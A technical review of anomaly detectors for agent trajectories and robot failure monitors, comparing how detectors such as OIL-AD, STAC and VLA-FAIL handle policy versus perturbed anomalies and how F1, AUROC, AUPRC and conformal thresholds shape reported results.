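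A competent agent with a different goal may change none of these statistics. Suppose normal taxis drive either north-east or south-west, and one driver heads north-west at the usual speed. The east–west position changes as it does on a south-western trip, and the north–south position changes as it does on a north-eastern trip. Only the combination is new, and DEXTER and DEEDEE can't detect it, however well they detect noise, because they have a separate forest for each measurement. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test noise that is correlated across measurements, which would have exposed the same weakness.

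Neither detector uses the agent's actions, so they can detect an unusual choice only if it changes the readings. PEDM uses the actions but would probably still miss a deliberate wrong turn.

A tester can check for this problem before running a detector on policy anomalies by comparing the detector's input statistics for normal runs and for runs of the changed agent. If DEEDEE's window means and similarities have the same distribution in both sets of runs for every measurement, its AUROC on that policy anomaly will be about 0.5, even if it was 0.96 on noise.

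## Experiments that test both kinds on the same detectors

To find out whether policy anomalies or perturbed anomalies are harder to detect, a tester has to give both to the same detectors. Wang and colleagues did this in the OIL-AD study with eight detectors and three datasets, covering taxis in Chengdu, ships near Australia and the simulated moon lander. Several detectors did far better on one kind than on the other, but which kind was easier depended on the detector and the dataset.

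### How OIL-AD scores a trajectory

OIL-AD, the detector that the study introduced, trains a neural network to imitate normal agents. In each state the network outputs a number q(s, a) for every action and converts these numbers into probabilities:

π̂(a|s) = exp q(s, a) / Σ_b exp q(s, b)

Wang and colleagues treat q(s, a) as an estimate of the future reward a normal agent could expect after action a. Averaging q over the actions gives the *state value*, v(s) = Σₐ π̂(a|s) q(s, a). The detector then calculates two features for each window of a trajectory.

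*Action optimality* compares the q of the action taken with the highest q available in that state. It is the area between these two curves over the window, with a minus sign, so it is zero if the agent always takes the best action. Because of the formula for π̂, the gap at a single step is

q(s, a*) − q(s, a) = log [π̂(a*|s) / π̂(a|s)],

where a* is the most probable action. At the taxi's crossing, a turn to the south would have a gap of ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.6. Kazari and colleagues used the same log ratio to judge teammates. It depends only on the policy terms.

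*Sequential association* measures whether the state values rise over time, using Spearman's rank correlation between the values and time. Under the toy taxi's rewards, a state n steps from the drop-off is worth 21 − n points, so the values in a twelve-step job start at 9 and rise by one point per step. The correlation is 1 if the values rise throughout the window and −1 if the taxi drives steadily away from its destination.

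State values don't rise in every job. Wang and colleagues assume an environment without random events and show that the value rises from one step to the next if

rₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γ) v(sₜ₊₁),

where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A constant cost per step until the goal satisfies this. A driver who earns a point for every square doesn't satisfy it, because less paid distance remains after each step. The feature therefore suits journeys and landings better than, say, a patrol robot that collects a steady reward.

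Imitation alone can't produce useful state values, because adding the same constant to every q in a state shifts v(s) by that constant but leaves the action probabilities unchanged. A second objective therefore trains the network to produce values that rise with time along normal trajectories. The first half of training uses only the imitation objective, and the second half uses both.

Wang and colleagues compared the learned values with estimates of the true values in OpenAI Gym's *Taxi* environment. The rank correlation was 0.997 for expert trips and 0.708 for trips with six random actions. The expert result is weak evidence, because training forces the learned values to rise, the true values also rise, and any two rising sequences have a rank correlation of 1. The result for trips with random actions is more informative, because the learned values must fall at roughly the right moments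 to produce it.

Finally, an isolation forest draws a boundary around the two features of normal windows, and the detector flags whatever falls outside. Imitators often fail when they act, because small errors take them into states that their examples don't cover. A detector doesn't have to act, and Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Detecting Anomalous Agent Decision Sequences Based on Offline Imitation Learning*, a short version of the study, that these errors may even help reveal abnormal patterns.

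### The test cases

The table shows how Wang and colleagues made their anomalies.

| | Chengdu taxis | Bass Strait ships | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training data | 6,023 trips to three destinations | 1,291 voyages by cargo ships and tankers | 8,000 flights by a well-trained agent |
| Policy anomaly | A detour replaces 60% of the trip and adds 20 grid steps | A detour replaces 60% of the voyage and adds 2 degrees | Flights by weaker agents |
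| Perturbed anomaly | At each step, a random action with probability 0.4 | Gaussian noise N(0, 0.05) in the recorded states | Gaussian noise N(0, 0.1) in the recorded states |
| Anomaly rate | 14.3% | 9.1% | 5% |

A ship's state is its latitude, longitude and speed, and its action is its course, rounded to north, east, south, west or staying put. Wang and colleagues expected this dataset to be the hardest because the ships have many destinations and no roads constrain their routes. They expected LunarLander to be the easiest because one agent with one goal produced all the normal flights. That agent earned an average reward of 281 (standard deviation 23), while the weaker agents averaged 57 (standard deviation 90).

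### Scores for each kind of anomaly

The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The first four detectors are general outlier methods. The *one-class support vector machine* draws a boundary around normal data, *Local Outlier Factor* compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, and *ECOD* measures how far each value lies in the tail of its distribution. *TS2vec* learns a numerical summary of a time series.

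| Detector | LunarLander, policy | LunarLander, perturbed | Taxis, policy | Taxis, perturbed | Ships, policy | Ships, perturbed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-class support vector machine | 69.1 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 38.7 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 22.2 | 92.3 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 14.8 |
| Isolation forest | 21.1 | 55.0 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| ECOD | 7.1 | 46.3 | 25.3 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
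| Recurrent autoencoder | 96.4 | 96.6 | 62.8 | 24.8 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| GM-VSAE | – | – | 65.2 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 23.7 |
| TS2vec | 80.2 | 81.3 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| OIL-AD | 99.8 | 98.0 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 39.6 | 45.5 |

On LunarLander, all six older detectors did better on perturbed anomalies. Local Outlier Factor detected every noisy flight but only 15% of the flights by weaker agents. If Wang and colleagues had tested only with noise, Local Outlier Factor would have looked excellent.

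On the taxi trips, GM-VSAE was the best of the older detectors for policy anomalies and the worst for perturbed ones, where it scored below the 25% that flagging every trip would get. Wang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders learn the order of events but may not be robust to small perturbations. This explanation is odd because a model robust to perturbations would tend to overlook them, and a random action at 40% of the steps is not a small perturbation.

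On the ships, five detectors did better on policy anomalies and three on perturbed ones. Local Outlier Factor had the largest advantage on policy anomalies, the opposite of its result on LunarLander. The table therefore doesn't suggest that either kind is harder in general.

OIL-AD had the highest F1 in every column and scored similarly on both kinds of anomaly. Its lead over the best older detector ranged from 1.4 points on noisy lunar flights to 34.8 points on randomly disturbed taxi trips. But most of its alarms about ships were false, with a precision of 29% for policy anomalies and 33% for perturbed ones. Wang and colleagues tuned every detector for the best F1, which an operator without labelled anomalies couldn't do.

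Much of the advantage comes from the two features. When Wang and colleagues gave them to Local Outlier Factor in place of the original data, its F1 on LunarLander's policy anomalies rose from 22.2 to 90.6, while its F1 on the perturbed ones fell from 92.3 to 86.7. The gap between the two kinds shrank from 70 points to four. Wang and colleagues state that every model improved with the new features, but their tables show an improvement in only 21 of 24 comparisons. Still, which anomalies a detector misses seems to depend at least as much on how it represents a trajectory as on how it separates normal trajectories from anomalous ones.

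The choice of test anomalies also affects how detectors rank on static data, where there are no agents, policies or sequences. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets, mostly tables of independent records, and generated four types of synthetic anomaly. Local Outlier Factor was the best unsupervised detector of *local* anomalies, which are unusual only compared with their neighbours, but it did poorly on anomalies that form a cluster of their own. A detector based on the distance to the nearest normal records was the best for *global* anomalies, which lie far from everything else. No unsupervised detector did well on all four types.

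Later studies that build on OIL-AD haven't repeated the comparison between the two kinds. Wang, Alpcan and colleagues tested their subgoal and diffusion detector only on edited routes, and Kim and colleagues used only detours. Kim and colleagues also trained and tested OIL-AD 20 times on ships from the same region and months. Its F1 had a standard deviation of six points, so differences of a few points in the ship columns may be due to chance.

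### What the ablation and the window sizes reveal

Wang and colleagues also trained the network with only one of its two objectives and left the rest of the detector unchanged. The table gives the F1 scores as percentages.

| Test | Imitation only | Rising values only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LunarLander, policy | 87.0 | 14.9 | 99.8 |
| LunarLander, perturbed | 66.2 | 27.7 | 98.0 |
| Taxis, policy | 66.2 | 79.4 | 80.4 |
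| Taxis, perturbed | 53.6 | 41.5 | 80.4 |
| Ships, policy | 30.6 | 40.4 | 39.6 |
| Ships, perturbed | 41.7 | 11.3 | 45.5 |

For the edited detours of taxis and ships, training on rising values alone works about as well as training on both rising values and imitation, which makes sense because a long detour takes the vehicle away from its destination for a while. For the weaker lunar landers, training on rising values alone is almost useless, while imitation alone gives 87.0. The study calls both detours and bad flying policy anomalies, but they leave different evidence. For perturbed anomalies, imitation alone works better than rising values alone in all three datasets.

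Wang and colleagues also varied the window length from 10% to 50% of the average normal trajectory. In general, a longer window for action optimality lowered the F1 score on policy anomalies and raised it on perturbed ones. They suggest that abnormal decisions are concentrated in a short period in a policy anomaly but spread over the whole trajectory in a perturbed one.

The earlier example with two possible actions shows why this would have such an effect. A normal agent takes the unusual action 5% of the time, and a noisy one 23%. Suppose the policy anomaly is three unusual actions in a row. The table shows how many standard deviations above normal the expected number of unusual actions in a window is.

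| Window | Noisy run | Three unusual actions in a row |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 steps | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 40 steps | 5.2 | 2.1 |

The noise adds evidence at every step, so its signal grows faster than the normal variation. Once the window contains all three unusual actions, extra steps add only variation. A single window length therefore works better for one kind of anomaly than for the other. A detector could avoid this by running a short window and a long one together, but it would raise more false alarms.

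The explanation is plausible for detours but hasn't been tested directly. Although each detour replaces 60% of the trip, its abnormal decisions could be concentrated where the vehicle leaves its route and where it returns, with ordinary driving in between. The weaker lunar landers have no obvious reason to make concentrated errors. A tester could settle this by plotting the action gap at each step for every kind of anomaly.

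Lengthening the window for sequential association lowered the F1 on perturbed anomalies for taxis but raised it for ships. Wang and colleagues note that a long window tends to hide small deviations. For example, swapping two neighbouring values in a rising sequence lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.90 in a window of five steps, but only to 0.9985 in a window of 20.

### Matching the severity of the two kinds

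The study gives clear evidence that the choice of anomaly can change the ranking of detectors. Its evidence about policy anomalies and perturbed anomalies in general is weaker, because each term means different things in different datasets. Policy anomalies are weak agents in LunarLander and edited routes in the other datasets. Perturbed anomalies are random actions for taxis and sensor noise for ships and landers. When Local Outlier Factor does better on noise in one dataset and on detours in another, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the dataset or from how the anomalies were made.

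The distinction is even less clear in the taxi data, where actions are derived from successive positions, so a random turn looks like the driver's choice. In the lander data, the noise affects only the recorded data, which can make normal actions look like mistakes. This may be one reason OIL-AD scored 98.0 on those flights even though it has no model of the next state.

A LunarLander experiment could separate these effects, because a tester can create all the needed anomalies in the simulator. The tester would train one weak agent and another that competently pursues a different goal, then disturb the normal agent's actions in some runs and its observations in others. All four sets of anomalous runs would share the same environment and normal data.

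The two kinds of anomaly would also need to be equally severe, or the experiment would compare a large anomaly of one kind with a small one of the other. Wang and colleagues chose the size of each anomaly separately. There are at least three ways to match their severity.

**Lost reward.** The weaker landers scored an average of 224 points less than the normal agent. The noisy flights lost no reward because the noise was only in the recorded data. To make the two kinds equally harmful, the tester could apply the noise during live flights and increase it until the average reward also falls to 57. The spread of rewards should match too, since an average of 57 can come from uniformly poor flights or from a mix of good landings and crashes. Matching lost reward is right for an operator who wants to know which kind of damage the detector would miss, but it doesn't make the changes equally easy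 to detect, since a harmful change can be hard to see.

The taxi detours add 20 steps to a trip of any length, while random actions add more steps to longer trips. On an open grid with four directions and a destination that lies diagonally, a random move is as likely to lead away from the destination as towards it. With random actions at 40% of the steps, the taxi therefore averages 0.6 squares of progress per step. A 30-step trip then takes about 50 steps, which matches the detour's 20 extra steps, but a 15-step trip gets only 10 extra steps. To match the two anomalies on every trip, the tester could make a noisy version of each trip, count its extra steps, and insert a detour that adds the same number into a copy of the original.

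Distance is harder to define for sensor noise. Suppose the noise of 0.05 in the ship data is a standard deviation in degrees, and a ship moves 0.04 degrees between reports. Consecutive recorded positions are then about 0.096 degrees apart on average, so over 100 reports the noise adds 5.6 degrees to the length of the recorded route. This is almost three times as much as the detour adds, even though each recorded position is close to the true one.

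The expected log-likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a trajectory gives an investigator who knows both policies. In the 40-step example, the noisy runs contained 7.6 nats of evidence and the policy anomalies 9.0. Raising the share of random actions from 40% to 44% brings the noisy runs to 9.0 as well. The test that raises an alarm at six or more unusual actions would then catch 96% of the noisy runs but still only 28% of the policy anomalies. Because the amount of evidence is now equal, the remaining difference comes from the form of the anomaly, which is what a comparison of the two kinds should measure.

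This method requires the probabilities of both policies, so it works for trained agents but not for edited taxi and ship routes, where distance is the practical choice. Noise in the readings of a deterministic simulator can also make the ratio infinite by producing records that are impossible under normal conditions.

Whatever the measure, the tester should fix the levels before seeing any detector's score, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can easily pick one that makes a favourite detector look good. Mittag and colleagues found that a severity setting can have different effects in different environments, and that a higher setting sometimes has a smaller effect. They therefore chose their levels using only the environment's behaviour.

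### Erratic robots and robots that calmly do the wrong thing

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides robot failures in a similar way. In *erratic* failures, the robot keeps changing its plan, for example by jittering between two ways around an obstacle. In *task progression* failures, it acts consistently but doesn't complete the task, for example because it confidently puts an object in the wrong place.

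These categories only partly correspond to perturbed and policy anomalies, since in both cases the robot follows its learned policy and fails because the scene is unfamiliar. But an erratic robot resembles an agent with random disturbances, and one that steadily does the wrong thing resembles a competent agent with another goal. The results therefore give some indication of which detectors would flag such an agent.

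Agia and colleagues built a monitor for each category and named the combination Sentinel. The monitor for erratic failures is called STAC, and it makes use of the way the robot plans. The robot's policy is a *diffusion policy*, which turns random numbers into a sequence of planned actions. It plans 16 actions, carries out the first four or eight, and plans again, so successive plans overlap. STAC works as follows:

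1. It samples between 32 and 256 plans each time the robot replans.
2. It compares the new plans with the previous ones over the steps that both cover.
3. It adds the difference to a running total and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

One measure of the difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are old plans, b and b′ are new plans, and k is close to 1 for similar plans and close to 0 for different ones. If half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, both before and after replanning, then D is close to zero. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would often give a large difference even though nothing had changed.

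The threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Because the total never falls, an alarm at any time means that the final total is also above the threshold. Agia and colleagues use this to prove an upper limit on the false alarm rate for runs like those used to set the threshold. The 50 successful runs used in simulation are enough to guarantee a rate of at most 5%, but with the ten used for the real robot, the lowest rate that the method can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

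The monitor for task progression failures is a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the run as on track or failing. Unlike detectors trained only on normal trajectories, it has an explicit description of the goal. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, but Agia and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because task progression failures develop slowly and rarely need an urgent response. They queried the model only twice per run, since more frequent queries would cost more and might add little if the scene had barely changed.

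The monitors were tested on robots that had to close a box, cover an object with a blanket or push a chair under a table. In the table below, the failures in the first row were mostly erratic, and those in the next two rows were mostly task progression failures. Each cell gives the share of failed runs that the monitor caught, followed by its false-alarm rate on successful runs.

| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Either |
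|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Close a box of unfamiliar size | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Cover an object in an unfamiliar place | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Close a box, task progression failures | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Push a chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

STAC catches almost every failure in the first test and almost none in the second. The low result in the second test is partly due to the definition of a task progression failure, which requires the plans to stay consistent. The 65% in the third test shows that the categories overlap in practice. The chair test had only ten failed and ten successful runs, so each run changes the rate for its group by ten percentage points.

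In the box test, the robot still succeeded with 41% of the unfamiliar boxes. These runs serve as an approximate negative control, because a good monitor should not flag them. Three detectors that measured the unfamiliarity of the camera images flagged all of these successful runs, while STAC flagged 7%. A detector of unfamiliar scenes can therefore catch every failure and still be unusable because of its false alarms.

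The vision-language models were less predictable. GPT-4o did well on the box but raised false alarms on 95% of the successful runs with the blanket, so Agia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the blanket and took a majority vote over several prompts. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Better vision-language models won't help STAC, which has no information about whether a consistent plan serves the task.

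### Later robot monitors

Independent tests have been less favourable to STAC. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compared several detectors on simulated robots and placed STAC among the top three in 9 of 16 cases. But STAC was the slowest in nearly all of them, and it typically raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended. This may be because STAC keeps a running total of differences. A failed run continues to the time limit, so it has longer to accumulate them than a successful run, which stops when the task is done. Some of STAC's alarms may therefore reflect the length of the run. The comparison left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so the results don't show how well STAC and that model work together.

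*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also combines two monitors, but for robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The first monitor, *action chunk consistency*, is similar to STAC but needs less computation because it compares only one old plan with one new plan. It divides the difference by the robot's speed and smooths the result over time. The second monitor measures the Mahalanobis distance between the activity in the network's last layer and that layer's activity on the training data. The combined detector raises an alarm when either monitor does.

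The experiments used two models, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each and on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus. For some of the tests, the table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | STAC | Plan consistency | Last-layer distance | Both combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
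| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| LIBERO-Plus average, X-VLA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| LIBERO-Plus average, π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Plan consistency did well where failing robots made fast, jerky movements, as in the block and kitchen tasks. Last-layer distance tended to do better where the robot kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on default movements. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, but their results support this only in part. Plan consistency alone beat the combination in five of the twelve pairings of a real task with a model, tied in three and lost in four. The combination's clearer advantage was that it often gave an earlier warning.

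STAC's results in the table depend heavily on the robot's model. STAC was almost perfect for X-VLA and poor for π0.5 on the same simulated benchmark. A monitor's score on one agent is therefore weak evidence about its score on another, even if the tasks and disturbances are the same.

Both monitors in *VLA-FAIL* can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's plans are consistent and its internal activity looks normal. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to catch these failures, as Agia and colleagues did. Of the robot failures discussed here, ignoring an instruction while moving competently is the closest to a policy anomaly, and detecting it seems to require information about the intended goal.

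In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) use a single visual detector for any deviation from normal runs. After an alarm, the robot pauses, then moves slightly, then starts again from a safe position. A false alarm only delays the robot, which makes a broad detector more acceptable. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the robot sometimes starts a recovery when it could have carried on.

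*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a visual anomaly detector first, then a vision-language model that checks only the flagged anomalies to separate real failures from harmless ones. This should reduce false alarms, but the second stage can't recover a failure that the first stage missed. If STAC were the first stage in the blanket test, the system could catch at most 12% of the failures, however good the vision-language model was. Running STAC and the vision-language model side by side caught 88%.

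*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which presents Sentinel again as one of its chapters, repeats the caution that erratic and task progression failures may not cover everything that can go wrong, so two monitors may still not be enough. For instance, a robot that closes a box but damages it along the way counts as a success in a test that checks only whether the box is closed. Agia and colleagues removed such runs by hand from the data that set STAC's threshold, because otherwise the monitor would have treated the damage as normal.

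## What F1, AUROC and false-alarm rates show and hide

The F1 scores in the OIL-AD comparison are hard to judge without knowing what a useless detector would get. Suppose a detector raises alarms at random on a share q of all trajectories, and the base rate is p. Its precision is then p and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q). This rises with q, so a detector with no information does best by flagging everything, which gives

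F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

### A floor for F1

The table compares this floor with the F1 scores of the older detectors in the study, all in percent.

| Test set | Base rate | Floor | Older detectors, policy anomalies | Older detectors, perturbed anomalies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chengdu taxis | 14.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 to 65.2 | 18.2 to 45.6 |
| Bass Strait ships | 9.1 | 16.7 | 16.5 to 31.3 | 14.8 to 23.7 |
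| LunarLander | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.1 to 96.4 | 46.3 to 96.6 |

Nine of the 14 scores on the ships lie within three points of the floor. TS2vec scored 16.5 on the ships' detours by flagging 67% of the abnormal voyages. Its precision of 9.4% implies that it also flagged about 65% of the normal ones, so its alarms barely distinguished abnormal voyages from normal ones.

A detector can score below the floor and still do better than chance. GM-VSAE scored an F1 of 18.2 on the randomly disturbed taxi trips, well below the floor of 25.0, but it caught 17% of the anomalies and flagged about 12% of the normal trips, which is slightly better than guessing. Its F1 is low mainly because it raised few alarms. Wang and colleagues report that they tuned all the models for the best F1, but with a low enough threshold, any detector flags every trip and reaches the floor, so the tuning presumably didn't cover the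 full range of thresholds.

The floor rises with the base rate, so a tester can raise F1 without improving the detector. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed this with a one-class support vector machine on kddcup, a standard dataset of network connections. They kept the detector's settings fixed and changed only how they split the data and chose the threshold. The shares and floors below follow from the dataset's base rate of 19.7%.

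| Test procedure | Anomalies in the test | Floor | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary split, 20% of the data for testing | 20% | 0.33 | 0.102 | 0.736 |
| The training part's anomalies moved to the test | 55% | 0.71 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| The same, with only 5% of normal records for testing | 83% | 0.91 | 0.940 | 0.735 |
| The same, with the threshold that gives the best F1 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.971 | 0.737 |

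An F1 of 0.971 is only 0.061 higher than the 0.91 that flagging every record would have scored. Kddcup also looked harder than the other two datasets under the first procedure but easier under the second.

F1 describes a detector's performance at one base rate of anomalies, so it is useful if operators will face a similar rate. Comparing F1 scores from tests with different rates is misleading. OIL-AD's scores of 80.4 on taxis and 39.6 on ships, for example, partly reflect the different shares of anomalies in the two tests. Fourure and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using F1 for anomaly detection and report AUROC instead, which goes further than their results require.

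Flagging everything is also a very low standard to beat. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes a slightly better trivial detector, which counts how many of a record's measurements fall in the top or bottom 5% of the training data, and uses it to show how simple methods can look convincing on current benchmarks. For agents, a similar baseline could use only the length of the run. If a new detector barely beats that baseline, the test gives little reason to think the detector has learned anything about behaviour.

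### Precision when anomalies are rare

For randomly disturbed taxi trips, OIL-AD had a precision of 79.3%, so about four alarms in five were right, and a recall of 81.6%. The base rate was 14.3%, so 143 of every 1,000 test trips were abnormal, and the detector caught about 117 of them. At 79.3% precision, it raised about 147 alarms in total, 30 or 31 of them false. Since 857 trips were normal, the false-alarm rate was about 3.6%.

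Now suppose that only one trip in 1,000 is abnormal, and that the recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. Among 100,000 trips there are 100 abnormal ones. The detector catches 82 of them and raises about 3,550 false alarms. Its precision is

82 / (82 + 3,550) ≈ 2.2%.

About 44 out of 45 alarms are now false. Even if 0.7% of trips were abnormal, the share that hand labelling found in Chengdu, precision would be only about 14%. At one abnormal trip in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be right.

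High precision in a test can therefore conceal large differences between detectors. For policy anomalies in LunarLander, OIL-AD had a recall of 100% and a precision of 99.6% at a base rate of 5%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%. With one abnormal flight in 1,000, its precision would still be about 83%. In the tests, the two precisions were 79.3% and 99.6%, but at the lower base rate they would be 2.2% and 83%. (The 83% is a rough figure, because a handful of extra false alarms in the test would change it a lot.)

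The calculation assumes that real anomalies are as easy to catch as manufactured ones and that normal trips in use resemble those in the test. Either assumption may be wrong, but the result is still much closer to what an operator would experience than the published precision is. Testers can make the calculation possible by publishing the recall, the false-alarm rate and the unit they refer to, such as a step, a window or a whole trip.

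Whether 2.2% is acceptable depends on how much work each alarm creates. If each alarm triggers an automatic recheck that takes one second, 3,550 false alarms may not matter. If a person has to watch a recording for ten minutes each time, the false alarms add almost 600 hours of work to the search for 82 bad trips.

### Setting a threshold without anomalies

To find the threshold with the best F1, a tester tries many thresholds and counts the hits and false alarms at each one. This requires labelled anomalies, which a deployed detector usually doesn't have. The best threshold also depends on the base rate of anomalies, so one chosen at a base rate of 14.3% is generally too low at 0.1%. In the kddcup example, choosing the best threshold added only 0.03 to F1. But the threshold it replaced was already set using the number of anomalies in the test, so the advantage over an operator without labels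 could be larger.

A threshold from normal data alone can't promise any particular recall, but it can limit false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any detector. The operator sets aside n normal runs that played no part in training and scores them. If higher scores mean more abnormal, a new run gets the *conformal p-value*

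p-value = (1 + number of set-aside runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector ranks a new run's anomaly score among the scores of set-aside normal runs. It raises an alarm if the new run is in the top fraction α of the ranking, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. With 99 set-aside runs and α = 5%, a new run triggers an alarm if no more than four of them score at least as high. A normal run from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and triggering a false alarm.

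The "+1" matters in small samples. With 20 set-aside runs, the 95th percentile is the 19th-lowest score, and a new normal run has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it. Under the formula, a new run raises an alarm only if it exceeds all 20 scores, which a normal run has a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of doing. With fewer than 19 set-aside runs, the formula can't raise an alarm at the 5% level. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which monitors robots with thresholds that change during the run, uses the uncorrected percentile, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

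The method guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate only on average over all the sets of normal runs an operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that this average gives little assurance to an operator whose one set is unlucky. With 99 runs, the binomial distribution gives a 44% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% and a 9% chance that it is above 8%. An operator who wants more certainty can raise the threshold to the second-highest of the 99 scores. The true rate is then at most 5% with 96% probability, but the detector will miss more anomalies. Bates and colleagues developed a correction that gives this kind of assurance for all thresholds at once.

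For an agent, the set-aside cases should be whole trajectories. Neighbouring steps resemble one another, so 100 steps from one trajectory contain much less information than 100 trajectories, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* stresses. One solution is to take the highest score from each normal trajectory and set the threshold using these maxima. If a new normal trajectory's maximum stays below the threshold, it causes no false alarm at any step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this method as simple but conservative.

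Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used such maxima for two-armed robots that handle cables in a data centre. They first smoothed each run's scores over 50 steps to reduce the effect of any single odd reading. They warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a different operator can change the scores of normal runs, so that the promised false-alarm rate no longer holds. Whoever runs the detector should therefore check this rate regularly and set a new threshold when the rate drifts.

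Supposedly normal runs may also include undetected anomalies. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that this often makes the detector raise too few alarms. Suppose five of the 99 set-aside taxi trips are dishonest and have the five highest scores. A new trip must then score higher than at least one of those five to trigger an alarm. Honest drivers will almost never trigger one, but many dishonest drivers will also go undetected. The operator may notice only the low false-alarm rate and conclude that the detector works unusually well.

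*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) used an anomaly detector to predict how often a robot would fail under new conditions. For one robot policy, a threshold set from 70 normal observations flagged most observations under the new conditions. The researchers judged this too many and recalculated the threshold, lowering the allowed alarm rate on normal data from 35% to 20%. This may have been reasonable for their purpose, but the threshold no longer depended on normal data alone, so the results for that policy are weaker evidence of how a detector would perform if it had never met abnormal conditions.

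### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it better than F1 for comparing tests. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends AUROC for these reasons. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that would give any operator far too many false alarms.

Suppose Detector A gives 80% of anomalies a higher score than any normal run and can't distinguish the other 20% from normal runs. Detector B gives every anomaly a score just above the 90th percentile of normal scores. Both have an AUROC of 0.90.

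| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall with 1% false alarms | 80% | 0% |
| Recall with slightly more than 10% false alarms | 82% | 100% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve, base rate 5% | 0.83 | 0.20 |

Detector B is useless if anomalies are rare and someone has to spend an hour on every alarm, but it is the better choice if handling an alarm takes no effort and a miss could kill someone.

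The *precision–recall curve* plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and the area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for using this curve when anomalies are rare. In their example, a classifier catches 60% of positive cases and flags 40% of negative ones. Its precision is 0.60 with ten cases of each kind but only 0.33 with five positive and 15 negative cases, although recall, the false-alarm rate and accuracy stay the same. A random detector's AUPRC equals the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.20 is below chance if half of the cases are anomalous but 20 times the chance level if 1% are.

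McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that rare positives by themselves make AUPRC the better measure. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen anomaly, and FPR(t) the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t. They show that

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)],

where P(score > t) is the share of all cases that would trigger an alarm. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes mistakes there count for more. AUROC gives every mistake the same weight. The choice between them should therefore depend on which mistakes matter. AUPRC suits an operator who can investigate only the highest-scoring runs, while AUROC is reasonable for comparing detectors when nobody yet knows how people will use them.

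AUPRC gives more weight to improvements among high-scoring runs, which is a disadvantage when comparing noise and changed policies. If a detector already scores noisy runs high and policy anomalies low, an improvement among the noisy runs raises AUPRC more than an equally large improvement among the policy anomalies. A developer who chooses between versions by AUPRC may therefore keep improving the detection of noisy runs, which was already good.

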